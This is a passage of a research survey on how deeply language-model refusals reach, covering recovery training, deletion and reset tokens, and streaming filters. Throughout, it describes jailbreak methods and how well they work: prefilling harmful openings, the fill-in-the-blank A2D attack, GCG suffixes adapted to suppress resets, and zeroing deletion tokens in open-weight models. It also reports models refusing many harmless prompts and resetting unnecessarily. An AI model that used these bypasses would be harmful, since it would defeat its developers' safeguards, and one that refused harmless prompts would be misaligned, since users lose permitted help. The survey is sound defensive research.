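Text fixed early in generation can matter even if it appears late in the response. A compliant phrase three-quarters of the way through still raised LLaDA's rate from 1.3% to 29.7%. In Dream, however, a compliant phrase at the halfway point had little effect, so Wang and colleagues' conclusion that early choices have a substantial effect regardless of position is too strong for that model. The first positions were the most influential in both models. Later phrases may have less effect partly because they leave less room for harmful text after them, and because the model can still fill the earlier blanks with a refusal.

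Another experiment made the model keep a refusal word at one chosen step if that word was already its leading prediction for some blank. This reduced harm most at the earliest steps and had little effect later. It changed nothing when no refusal word was leading, so the effect may fade partly because later steps offer fewer chances to intervene.

*A2D* tests whether generation order matters, using an attack that gives the model a harmful text with blanks to fill. The attack succeeded 77–88% of the time on three diffusion models under each of five filling orders, so the danger of continuing from harmful text doesn't depend on generating tokens from left to right.

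Diffusion models also show refusals that appear and then vanish. In 98% of LLaDA's harmful responses, a refusal word was the top prediction for one of the first 16 positions at some step, but the model kept such a word in only 4.1%. In its safe responses, the figures were 100% and 98%. However, Wang and colleagues' word lists were loose, and the list for Dream included "really" and "information", so some of these signals may have had nothing to do with refusing.

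They then changed the software to keep a refusal word if it remained a strong candidate for three steps in a row. Under the fill-in-the-blanks attack on HarmBench, harmful responses fell from 40.5% to 34.0% for LLaDA and from 26.5% to 12.8% for Dream. Left-to-right models have no such tentative stage, because each token is final once the software draws it.

### Failures with no clear turning point

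The safe-set view explains little when the model misjudges a request from the outset. Howard and colleagues' results suggest that this is common. At temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 73.7% of harmful WildJailbreak requests that contained no jailbreak. Raising the temperature to 2 lowered this only to 71.9%, so most of the failures to refuse occurred even without sampling noise. Noise mattered more for Qwen3.8-27B, whose refusal rate fell from 88.3% to 78.7%.

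A response can be harmless without containing a refusal. When the model complies because it has misunderstood the request, it starts outside the safe set rather than leaving it during the response. That description is accurate, but it doesn't explain the misunderstanding or suggest how to fix it.

Harm that builds up from harmless parts is also hard to analyze this way, even within a single response. A response might give a private person's address, then their gym, then the time they usually leave work, which together could help a stalker. Some token must still take the text into the failure set, but two sensible judges could easily choose different tokens. The harmful margin helps little here because there may be no harmful span to compare with a refusal.

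## Can a model be trained to return to refusal from any point?

Ordinary safety training gives a model little practice at turning back from a harmful response, because the model rarely starts one. Researchers have tried to provide that practice by putting harmful openings into the training data. Models trained this way usually return to refusal after a short harmful opening, but less reliably after a longer one. Two theorems seem to give stronger guarantees, but only under assumptions that real training may not meet.

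### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues built recovery examples from 256 triplets of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Each example consists of the request, the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and then the refusal. In one example, the response reads "Step 1: Gather phosphorus I cannot fulfill your request."

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimize

0.2 · E[ −log p(r | x, a(≤k)) ] + 0.8 · E[ −log p(y | z) ],

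where a(≤k) is the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half of the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise k is equally likely to be any length from 1 to 100. The loss counts the tokens of the refusal but not those of the harmful opening, so the model doesn't learn to write the opening itself. In the other term, z is a harmless instruction and y is the answer the model gave before this training, which discourages changes to its ordinary behavior.

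One pass through the triplets contains about 128 harmful openings, an average of 1.3 per length. The model therefore has to generalize from very few examples. The table gives attack success rates before and after training.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix (GCG), HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
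| Adversarial suffix (GCG), AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Prefilling became far less effective, but it still succeeded 4.5% of the time on average, so some of these prefixes lie outside the closed-loop safe set at 99%. The training also raised the KL divergence from the base model at later tokens of harmful answers, which is expected if safety training now affected those tokens.

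The suffix attack lost less of its power. It searches for a suffix that makes the model begin with something like "Sure, here is". The suffix stays in the prompt while the model writes and may also raise the risk of harm after that opening, so recovering from the opening may not be enough to resist the attack.

Extra training on refusals probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the version of the model that Lyu and colleagues trained only on ordinary refusals was still easy to attack with a prefill.

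However, the effect may not survive later training. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data reduced their model's safety less than the original model's, but that fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo that safety. In Zhang and colleagues' deep-prefill tests, the Gemma model with similar training lost most of its protection after even brief fine-tuning on harmless data.

### What happens beyond the trained depth?

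The prefills in the table are at most 40 tokens long, well within the 100 tokens used in training. Lyu and colleagues trained on openings of exactly 50 tokens and tested on openings of up to 100. For Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate rose from 4.2% at 50 tokens to 20.6% at 75 and 29.0% at 100. For Gemma-2-9B, it rose from 13.5% at 50 tokens to 22.0% at 75 and then barely changed.

Protection therefore weakens beyond the trained depth but doesn't vanish. Both models did better at 25 tokens, another length absent from training, than at 50. The amount of harmful text that has built up seems to matter more than whether its length matches the training examples. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues' Gemma model still refused about half the time after 500 tokens.

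Training on longer openings would probably extend the protection, but any finite set of examples leaves even longer openings untested. A mathematical guarantee would have to cover openings that nobody has tried.

### A penalty for failing to recover

Young proposes an objective that rewards recovery at every position. Let R be a set of recovery tokens, such as "I" and "Sorry", that could begin a refusal. At each position, the model pays a penalty proportional to the probability that its next token is not in R. The objective to minimize becomes

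λ · E[harm] + μ · E_Q[ Σ γ^(t−1) · (1 − p(R | prefix)) ] + KL(model‖base).

The developer chooses Q, a distribution of harmful prefixes. The number μ sets the size of the penalty. The number γ is at most 1, and if it is below 1, the penalty shrinks at later positions.

To find the effect of the penalty, consider one prefix beyond the harm horizon, where the next token no longer affects the harm score. Let p₀ be the base model's probability of writing a recovery token there and p the new probability. Also write β for μγ^(t−1). The change that costs the least KL multiplies all recovery tokens' probabilities by one factor and all the others by another. That leaves a single number p to choose, and the quantity to minimize is

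β(1 − p) + p · ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + β.

The penalty therefore adds μγ^(t−1) to the log-odds of a recovery token. Suppose p₀ is 0.01, so the odds are 1 to 99, and μ is 6. At the first token, ignoring the harm term, the penalty multiplies the odds by e⁶, or about 403. The odds become roughly 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80.

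| Position | Recovery probability, γ = 0.99 | Recovery probability, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Token 101 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Token 501 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

With γ = 0.99, the probability falls below one half at token 28, so an attacker would only have to supply 27 tokens. Doubling μ would raise that number by only 69. With γ = 1, the protection never fades, but in this example the KL divergence stays at about 3.2 at every position, which adds up to 1,600 over 500 tokens. Young concludes that deeper safety may reduce fluency or knowledge.

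That conclusion is probably too pessimistic for prefixes the model would never write itself. The penalty averages over prefixes from Q, while the KL term averages over the model's own responses. In an appendix, Young shows that if a prefix is 1,000 times as likely under Q as under the model, β is effectively 1,000 times larger. An ideal model could then recover almost every time with almost no increase in the KL term, which gives little weight to changes in text the model doesn't produce. The table's figures apply unadjusted only when a prefix is equally likely under Q and the model. A real network has less freedom, because changing its weights for one prefix also changes its behavior on others.

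### Which prefixes does the guarantee cover?

Young also proves a lower bound on recovery. Suppose the base model gives recovery tokens a probability of at least p_min after essentially every prefix from Q. Then, at every position beyond the harm horizon up to T, the log-odds of recovery tokens under the ideal trained model are at least the log-odds of p_min plus μγ^(T−1).

The guarantee covers only the prefixes in Q. If a developer fills Q with harmful openings in English, the guarantee does not cover the same openings in Korean, or a harmful span in the middle of a refusal. An attacker can look for prefixes that the developer left out. A closed-loop safe set differs from a robust one in the same way, except that here a probability distribution specifies the possible insertions.

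The bound can also be very weak. The softmax ensures that p_min is above zero, but after a long harmful passage it could be one in a million. Raising the recovery probability to one half would then require adding 13.8 to its log-odds. With γ = 0.99, doing this at token 501 takes a μ of about 2,100.

A model can also satisfy the penalty without refusing, by writing the recovery token "I" and continuing with "would heat it slowly". Recovery examples avoid this because they train the model on a whole refusal. Young presents the penalty as a theoretical justification for such examples but reports no experiments with it. The comparison also leaves out how models generalize. Recovery examples correspond to a Q with nothing beyond 100 tokens, so the theorem doesn't apply there, but trained models still retain some protection.

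### Training on the worst insertion

If an attacker can choose where to insert harmful text, training should arguably prepare the model for the worst choice. This is a minimax problem, in which one player minimizes a quantity that the other tries to maximize:

min over weights of E[ max over s in A of −log p(r | s) ].

For each request, the adversary picks whichever prefix s in a set A makes the refusal r least likely. The developer then adjusts the model's weights to make refusal more likely from that prefix. If training could make refusal nearly certain even from the worst prefix, every prefix in A would be safe.

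Lyu and colleagues use a modified version of this. For each request, they take an ordinary refusal, cut it at 32 random places and add the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer at each cut. They then compute the harmful margin for each of the 32 prefixes, defined here as the average log-probability per token of the rest of the harmful answer minus the same average for the most likely of four refusal phrases. They train the model to restart the original refusal after the prefix with the largest margin.

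The adversary maximizes the margin while the developer minimizes a different loss, so this isn't a true minimax problem. If the model is likely to write neither the refusal nor the harmful answer after a given prefix, the loss is high but the margin is low, and the adversary may pass over that prefix. The search also covers only 32 cuts and a single harmful answer. Lyu and colleagues describe the method as a practical substitute and an initial step.

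It works well against the kind of attack it trains on. The table gives success rates with 100 harmful tokens, twice the length used in training.

| Model | Inserted in a refusal, after training on openings | Inserted in a refusal, after worst-case training | At the start, after training on openings | At the start, after worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 34.3% | 5.9% | 20.9% | 21.2% |
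| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.3% | 10.4% | 29.0% | 23.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.8% | 6.6% | 22.6% | 29.2% |

Worst-case training greatly reduced harm after insertions but had no consistent effect on harm after prefilling. Oddly, these models recover much better from 100 harmful tokens when part of a refusal comes before them, possibly because the training target is the same refusal whose opening is already in the prefix. The model may be learning to go back and repeat that refusal, which it can't do when the harmful text comes first. Inserting the harmful span into a harmless answer that contains no refusal would test this.

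The training also helped against attacks that change only the prompt. On 200 HarmBench requests, the success rate of GCG against Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. The success rates of PAIR and TAP, which use another language model to rewrite the request, fell from 7.5% and 5.5% to 1.0% each. But these results compare the trained model with the original, not with one trained on harmful openings. Lyu and colleagues also don't compare the worst of the 32 insertions with one chosen at random, so we don't know how much the adversary's choice contributes.

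### Can training make refusal absorbing?

A model that recovers could still drift back into harm later. Kao and colleagues offer a theorem about how training could prevent this by making refusal absorbing. They treat the model as a Markov chain and fine-tuning as a series of changes to its transition matrix:

Q(t) = Q(0) + α · γ^t · B.

Q here is the transition matrix, not Young's distribution of prefixes. The matrix B gives the direction of the change, with positive entries for staying in a refusal and negative entries for leaving one. The learning rate α sets the size of the change, and γ is a discount factor below 1. By the theorem, if α is large enough and training lasts long enough, the probability of staying in a refusal comes within any chosen distance δ of 1.

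In their example, the model initially stays in a refusal with probability 0.7 and leaves with probability 0.3. B is +1 for staying and −1 for leaving, γ is 0.9 and δ is 0.01. With these values, the theorem requires 65 updates and an α above 0.08, and they choose 0.081.

Taken literally, the formula doesn't give the claimed result. Since γ^t shrinks as t grows, the probability of staying after 65 updates is 0.7 + 0.081 · 0.9⁶⁵, or about 0.7001. The proof instead adds up all the updates, which total about 0.81. That gives invalid probabilities of 1.51 for staying and −0.51 for leaving.

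Kao and colleagues acknowledge that large updates cause this problem. They address it by replacing negative entries with zero and dividing each row by its total, which turns 1.51 and −0.51 into exactly 1 and 0. Without this step, the theorem fails in their own example, because 1.51 is not within 0.01 of 1. In the proof, they avoid the problem by choosing the α that makes the sum 1. Here, that α is 0.03, which is below the theorem's minimum.

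With the renormalization, the conclusion is correct but not very informative, because the theorem assumes that every update pushes in the right direction, and refusal becomes absorbing once the total push exceeds the initial probability of leaving. Real fine-tuning changes weights that all prefixes share, which is not guaranteed to have the same effect as adding a fixed matrix. The February 2025 preprint also separately assumes that refusal is already absorbing, which would make training unnecessary.

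A four-state simulation by Kao and colleagues doesn't settle the question either. The probability of leaving the refusal state fell from about 0.75 to below 0.01 over 50 updates. But they set γ to 1, so the theorem's condition on training time, which divides by log γ, is undefined.

Even if the theorem held for real models, it wouldn't solve the problem of recovery. In the two-state example, training changes only what happens after a refusal. A prefill would put the model in the other state, where its probability of moving to a refusal is still only 0.2. Inserted text can also take the response out of a refusal, however rarely the model would leave one by itself.

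Kao and colleagues also tested a training method on real models. The method rotates the phrases of each training response so that the refusal appears in different positions. Gemma 2B's average safety score on HEx-PHI requests was 0.42 after training on ordinary refusals, 0.46 after training on recovery examples and 0.61 after training on the rotated responses. A Llama model with only 1 billion parameters judged the responses, and the scores don't directly measure recovery after a harmful opening. Kao and colleagues warn that rotation could also trap the model in states other than refusal and make it less useful, so they advise stopping the training as early as possible.

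They also suggest that several shallowly trained models could replace one deeply trained model. But if the combined system fails whenever any of its W models fails, each model's risk must be at most ε/W to keep the total at ε, which makes the task harder. Majority voting can relax this requirement when there are many models, but the proof assumes that they fail independently, and a prefill that works on one model may well work on the others.

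### Making an early decision explicit

Ma and colleagues take the opposite approach. They argue that if the start of a response largely determines the rest, developers should use it to make the model commit to a decision. Their ShallowDefend models therefore write a line about the user's intent and a decision before replying.

An explicit decision is easy to reward because each training conversation is built from a request already known to be harmful or harmless, so software can check whether the model wrote the right label. The model gets a reward of 1 if the label in its last turn is correct and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. Without the reply requirement, the model could do well on harmful requests by writing only "REFUSE". Another version uses a classifier to score the reply and lets the model choose "SAFE-REDIRECT", which means steering the conversation toward something harmless.

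The training data contains equal numbers of harmless conversations and attacks in which the user spreads a harmful request over several messages. In the results table, MHJ is a benchmark of attacks written by people, XSB is a second set of harmless prompts for measuring unnecessary refusals, and MT-Bench scores conversation quality from 1 to 10.

| Model | Safe replies, average of five attack sets | Safe replies, MHJ | Refused on XSTest | Refused on XSB | MT-Bench |
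|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 6.20 |
| Instructed to decide first, untrained | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% | 5.61 |
| Trained, reward for the label | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% | 5.86 |
| Trained, reward from the classifier | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 50.0% | 5.21 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% | 6.08 |
| Instructed to decide first, untrained | 71.8% | 46.9% | 14.8% | 37.9% | 7.33 |
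| Trained, reward for the label | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% | 7.36 |
| Trained, reward from the classifier | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% | 42.6% | 6.96 |

These attacks use only the user's messages, so the figures aren't comparable with those for prefilling, but they show that a safety decision can be effective without being deep. The decision line was the most important part of the format. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama without it, the model did worse against the human-written attacks than the original. Leaving out the line about intent weakened the model's defenses much less.

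Training changed the reply as well as the label. When the researchers forced models to write "COMPLY", the untrained models' safety fell sharply, but the trained models still gave mostly safe replies. Under random sampling at various settings, trained models also almost never switched to "COMPLY" across 1,248 responses to direct harmful requests.

To test how far the protection extends, Ma and colleagues forced the model to write "REFUSE" and then supplied the first tokens of a harmful reply. In untrained models, a few tokens removed most of the protection. The trained Llama model lost it gradually, but the trained Qwen3 model was hardly better than the untrained one when more tokens were supplied. A model that decides early to refuse therefore still needs to learn to recover after a harmful reply has begun.

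The researchers exclude attackers who can write into the model's response. This exclusion is reasonable for a company whose service rejects prefills, but not for someone who releases a model's weights. A company could also have its software read the model's decision and send a fixed refusal whenever the label is "REFUSE". This would make refusal absorbing without any theorem about training, but it wouldn't help when the model wrongly decides to comply.

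### What does the extra safety cost?

Recovery examples seem to do little harm in ordinary use. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to general instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. Qi and colleagues' model won 49.5% of these comparisons, down from 51.8%. Zhang and colleagues' Gemma model with recovery training refused slightly fewer XSTest prompts than the ordinary version.

The side effects of worst-case training are unknown. Lyu and colleagues gave harmless instructions the same weight as refusals in the loss, but they report no results for usefulness or unnecessary refusals. This is a serious omission because a model that refused everything would score perfectly against every attack they tried.

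ShallowDefend makes models refuse more harmless prompts. After training with the reward for the label, both models refused more than half of the harmless prompts in XSB. Part of the increase may come from the training data, because other methods also caused more refusals with the same data. Qwen3 refused 40.9% of XSB prompts after ordinary fine-tuning and 53.5% after MTSA, a form of preference training. It gave safe replies to 59.9% of the attacks after ordinary fine-tuning, 84.8% after MTSA and 93.4% after ShallowDefend. So ShallowDefend improves safety more than these methods do, with a similar rate of unnecessary refusals, though that rate is still high.

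ShallowDefend changed the average score on six general benchmarks by at most about half a point. These tests bypass the chat format, so the model never writes a decision before answering. They show that the model kept its knowledge and skills, but not that it remained equally helpful as an assistant. On MT-Bench, which uses the chat format, Llama got worse and Qwen3 improved. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen3's score even more, to 7.53, so the explicit decision probably didn't cause the improvement.

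A model that can return to refusal at any token can also do so by mistake at any token. If the probability of wrongly breaking off a harmless answer is 0.0001 per token, the model will fail to finish about 18% of 2,000-token answers. Benchmarks of short questions would largely miss this. A better test would count how often the model stops partway through long, legitimate answers with alarming content, such as a history of chemical warfare. Young notes that refusing in the middle of an answer can also be worse than finishing it and adding context, as in the earlier example of coming off a medicine.

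## What changes if the model may withdraw text it has written?

A model trained to recover can stop in the middle of a harmful answer, but the harmful opening stays in the response. Several research groups have therefore trained models to delete text. This gives the model a new action that returns the visible response to an earlier state, so the final answer need not include the harmful opening.

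Cundy and Ermon (2023), in *SequenceMatch*, formally described a way for a model to withdraw text, to improve text quality rather than safety. At each step, the model can add a token or use a backspace to remove the last one. They argue that after a mistake, there may be no natural continuation that leads back to text like the training data. Without a backspace, the model may then be unable to return, however strongly training encourages it to.

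The safety designs below separate the text that the user sees from the text that the model reads. An ordinary token y changes the visible response v to (v, y), while a command to delete X tokens removes the last X tokens of v. The judge reads v, which gets shorter after a deletion, but the model still reads the deleted text and the command, so the prefix keeps growing.

If the judge reads only the finished visible response, harm is no longer an absorbing state. Even a harmful draft is viable, because the model can delete it. Whether the model will delete it is again a question about the closed-loop system.

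In the invented chain, a response that starts from the compliant opening becomes harmful 90% of the time. Suppose that the model notices 90% of its harmful drafts, deletes them and tries once more with the usual risk of 0.009. The overall risk after the opening falls to

0.9 · 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.009 ≈ 0.097.

Nearly all the remaining risk comes from harmful drafts the model fails to notice. But deleting a draft helps only if the model behaves safely afterward. If a jailbreak prompt raises the risk of every attempt to 0.72, the same model still produces harmful output about 54% of the time.

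### A rude remark about basil

Suppose someone asks how to repot a basil plant, and the model writes: "Choose a pot with drainage holes. Fill a third of it with compost. Any idiot can manage this part." Counting each word and full stop as one token, the first two sentences together have 15 tokens and the rude one has 7.

With a reset, the model writes a special token and the software discards all 22 tokens. The visible response is then empty, so the model has to write the advice about the pot and the compost again before it can continue.

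With a partial deletion, the model signals to delete the last 7 tokens. The visible response then ends at "Fill a third of it with compost." and continues with "Loosen the roots gently." If the rude remark had come after 1,500 tokens of good advice, a reset would have discarded all of that advice, while a partial deletion would still have removed only 7 tokens.

### The reset token

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B to use a reset token. Their training data contained 12,260 pairs of responses to general requests and 1,367 pairs of one safe and one unsafe response. They cut each unsafe response at random places until a classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged the opening unsafe. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to follow that opening with the reset token and the safe response, which is a recovery example with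 a reset token added.

Fine-tuning alone had little effect, because the models rarely used the reset token. Direct preference optimization then taught them when to use it. In some training pairs, the preferred response resets after an unsafe opening, and the other continues without resetting. In the rest, the preferred response is safe throughout, and the other resets after a safe opening and then turns unsafe.

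During generation, the software hides everything up to and including the reset token. The table compares models trained with resets to models trained on the same data without them.

| Share of harmful responses | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, reset | Llama, ordinary | Llama, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests, temperature 0 | 10.8% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| Plain harmful requests, temperature 1 | 25.2% | 7.6% | 14.4% | 2.8% |
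| At least one harmful response in ten samples | over 80% | 39% | 66% | 16% |
| Prefilling | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| GCG | 77.0% | 32.0% | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| AutoDAN | 82.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 37.0% |
| GCG adapted to suppress resets | 82.0% | 27.5% | 73.0% | 21.0% |

The gain is largest under random sampling and prefilling, where the model is most likely to enter a bad state, either by chance or because it is forced into one. The MT-Bench score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 for Llama and fell from 5.20 to 4.96 for Gemma.

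The Llama model reset on 49.9% of the plain harmful requests, although the ordinary version gave harmful responses to only 5.2% of them. Many of the resets were probably unnecessary. In one example, the model refused, reset and refused again. On harmful requests, users waited about a second longer for the first token that was not withdrawn, and the system produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this delay and slowdown and reduced safety only a little. The models hardly ever reset on ordinary requests.

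Resets did less well in a later test on a reasoning model. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) compares them with RECAP, which starts the model from flawed reasoning and rewards it for recovering without deleting anything. When the researchers supplied flawed reasoning, the model with resets gave safe responses 67.5% of the time, compared with 79.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 98.7% for RECAP. But resets beat ordinary reinforcement learning on both sets of jailbreak prompts. The training method may account for part of the difference, because only the model with resets learned from fixed examples instead of reinforcement learning.

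### BSAFE and deletion from a chosen point

In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted models to correct a single offensive remark without discarding pages of good text. They had Gemma 2 27B write 128,000 questions and answers in which harmful passages appear at any point, each paired with a safe replacement. They also included ordinary instructions and mathematics problems to preserve the models' other skills.

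A BSAFE model writes a marker, repeats the faulty passage word for word, writes a second marker and then gives the replacement. In the basil response, the markers and the repeated passage take 9 tokens. The markers can name the type of violation, so an operator serving a medical researcher could make corrections of medical advice rarer without affecting corrections of racism.

The main test used 100 responses that began helpfully and then turned toxic, with the attacker supplying the text up to that point. Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully in 52% of cases before the training and 9% after it. A version trained with "resetting" did so in 45%. That figure may not measure the reset token at all, because the description of the experiment attributes the resetting method to Qi and colleagues, who used recovery examples and deleted nothing. The results may therefore not show that partial deletion works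 better than resets.

Accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks changed by at most half a percentage point. Sel and colleagues describe the effect on efficiency as minimal but report no measurements of speed.

### Reinforcement learning with backtracking feedback

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (RLBF; Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) shortened the correction to two tokens, one for the type of violation and one for the number of tokens to delete.

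They also changed the training data, because BSAFE's synthetic answers had made the model worse at ordinary conversation. A judge preferred its answers to those of a normally trained model only 28.2% of the time. The new method, BSAFE+, starts with good answers written by the model and inserts a harmful passage into each. The number of tokens to delete is then known, and the original answer provides the right continuation. The judge preferred the answers of a model trained on 300,000 such examples 49.4% of the time.

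Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes whole responses, and a second language model, the critic, looks for violations and sets the reward:

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe response without deleting anything | +1 |
| Deleted a real violation and continued well | +1 |
| Deleted a real violation but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Deleted harmless text | −0.5 |
| Left a violation in place | −1 |

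The model receives the same reward for writing something harmful and then deleting it as for never writing it. Apart from an extra penalty for repeating violations from the training examples, little discourages the model from writing harmful drafts.

The next table gives attack success rates across Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The requests come from LMSYS, a collection of chat conversations.

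| Training | Harmful requests | Harmful text inserted mid-response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 24–28% | 68–81% |
| Reinforcement learning without deletion | 22–25% | 61–72% |
| BSAFE+ examples only | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| RLBF | 1–2% | 3–7% |

The examples alone were enough to teach the model to handle inserted text, but it also needed reinforcement learning to handle plain requests, where it has to correct harmful text it wrote itself. This fits the earlier point that training works best on the states it covers.

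When the researchers blocked the deletion tokens in one RLBF model, its rate of unsafe final responses to plain requests rose from 1% to 18%, so about one request in six depended on deletion for a safe response. When they blocked deletion only in the middle of the response, the rate was 7%.

For GCG, the reported success rates fell from 65.6% to 4.7% on AdvBench and from 36.5% to 4.3% on HEx-PHI. But the starting figures are identical to those Qi and colleagues reported for Llama-2-7B-Chat, while the other RLBF experiments used Gemma 2 and Llama 3, so the comparison may mix different models.

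Scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics barely changed. On average, a correction took about 79 fewer tokens than the same correction in BSAFE's format, which saves roughly 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on a hosted model. Sel and colleagues don't report how the delay compares with that of a model that never deletes text.

### Does the model notice the fault, and what does it do next?

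The three papers cover the main objections unevenly:

| Possible weakness | Reset token | BSAFE | RLBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misses the fault | tested | tested with prefilling only | tested |
| An attacker suppresses deletion | tested | not tested | tested |
| The user has already read the text | not tested | not tested | buffer proposed, not tested |
| A tool has already acted | not tested | not tested | not tested |

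How often a model resets depends heavily on the prompt. The Gemma model with resets used the reset token in 92.7% of responses under prefilling but only 23.5% under AutoDAN, which hides the request in a long role-play. Zhang, Chi and colleagues also show a response in which the Llama model wrote a threatening message to an actor and never reset.

The RLBF paper tests a weaker critic, which was right 82% of the time on a small validation set instead of about 98%. Models trained with it still gave harmful responses to only 2–4% of plain requests. The paper doesn't report how often the finished models delete harmless text.

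A separate guard model could check for faults instead, but it has to judge unfinished text. *FreoStream* (2026) notes that such guards therefore block too much sensitive but harmless text and become less reliable under jailbreaks.

A reset also doesn't help if the next attempt is harmful. Under AutoDAN, the Llama model reset in 84.5% of responses, yet 37.0% of all responses were harmful. Even if all of the 15.5% without a reset were harmful, at least 21.5% of all responses were harmful after a reset. This is an exception to the researchers' observation that text after a reset is almost always safe.

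*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) deletes the latest tokens when a guard model flags them, and returns the model's internal state to the earlier point. Sampling again from there left 10.06% of Qwen2.5-7B's responses harmful, compared with 12.28% without any intervention. When the model first had to criticize what it had written, the rate fell to 4.53%. Going back to the same prefix leaves the model with the same probabilities, so it may well repeat the mistake. The reset token and RLBF may have an advantage here because they keep the deleted text where the model can read it.

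### Can an attacker stop the deletion?

Zhang, Chi and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the model's weights but can't write the reset token or change its probability directly. Their adapted version of GCG searches for a suffix that minimizes

−log p(harmful target) + Σ max(0, 5 + log p(reset)).

The sum runs over every token of the target, because a single reset anywhere would defeat the attack. Each term is zero once the probability of a reset at that token is below e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. When the model resets later in the response, the attack adds the new text to the target and searches again.

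Even with an hour of computing per request, this attack did about as well as ordinary GCG. AutoDAN, which doesn't try to prevent resets, did better against both models. RLBF's success rates were the same under the adapted attack as under ordinary GCG.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can set the probability of the deletion tokens to zero. The attack rules in these experiments don't allow this. The 18% for RLBF with its deletion tokens blocked roughly indicates the result on plain requests, and a jailbreak would probably make it worse.

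### Text that the user has already read

Chat services usually show a response while the model is still writing it, so the user may have already read a sentence by the time the model deletes it. If the judge counts the worst partial response the user saw, deletion works only on text the software hasn't shown yet.

If the software always hides the latest b tokens, the model can delete a passage before the user sees any of it only if the passage began within those b tokens. A buffer of 40 tokens is more than enough for the rude remark about basil. A reset after 500 tokens would need a buffer of 500, and the user would see nothing during those 500 tokens. The reset-token experiments avoid this problem because they measure only the final output.

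CARE tests the compromise. With a 40-token buffer, users waited an average of 57 tokens, including corrections. Larger buffers reduced harmful responses to about 1% at an average wait of 120 tokens, but also lowered response quality. With a small buffer, giving the model more attempts stopped reducing harmful responses at around 4.5%. *C-SafeGen* (2026) instead checks and backtracks one claim at a time, with a setting that trades speed for strictness.

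Commercial services already choose whether their content filters check text before or after users see it. By default, Amazon's Bedrock holds back each part of a response until the filter has checked it, but customers can choose an asynchronous mode, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). Microsoft announced an asynchronous filter for its Azure OpenAI service that shows text immediately, and warned that the extra speed can reduce safety.

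### A tool call that has already run

An agent can always return its context to an earlier point, but it often can't undo what it has done in the outside world. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort actions into four classes: those that change nothing, such as reading a file; those that can be reversed, such as creating a file; those that can be reversed for a fee, such as booking a ticket; and those that can't be reversed, such as settling a payment. They prove that no algorithm can avoid the cost of reversing the third class or reverse the fourth at all, which follows directly from the definitions.

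They put a sent email in the third class because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) put deliberate delivery to outsiders in their most severe class, even if the sender can delete the stored message. *Can You Undo It?* counts a change as exactly restorable only if there is a full record of the earlier state, there is permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The stricter rule suits safety better, since a correction doesn't take back a leaked password. Even a backup may not be enough, because in Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a file's old version also erased edits that someone else had made since.

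Deleting a tool call can still work if the call hasn't run yet. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes software that discards the faulty part of a call while the model is still writing it. Before running an action, *CoAgent* (2026), a system for preventing conflicts between agents, saves whatever it would need to undo it. Emails and payments can't be undone, so CoAgent holds them back until the agents with priority have finished.

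## Can a learned reachability score prevent harm several tokens ahead?

If software could predict harm several tokens ahead, it could redirect the response before the model wrote anything that needed deleting. Reachability analysis, the study of which states lead into a failure set, provides a score for making this prediction. The exact score is infeasible to compute for real models, so researchers train small networks to estimate it.

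### The smallest margin still to come

Let ℓ(s) be the safety margin of prefix s, which is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. If the model always takes the most likely token, each prefix has only one future. The safety value function is the smallest margin along that future:

V(s(t)) = min over τ ≥ t of ℓ(s(τ)).

The smallest margin from now on is either the present one or the smallest from the next token on, so

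V(s(t)) = min{ ℓ(s(t)), V(s(t+1)) }.

A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state in terms of the value of the next one. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a sum in this equation, so good steps can make up for bad ones. If the equation uses a minimum instead, no earlier or later step can make up for the worst one.

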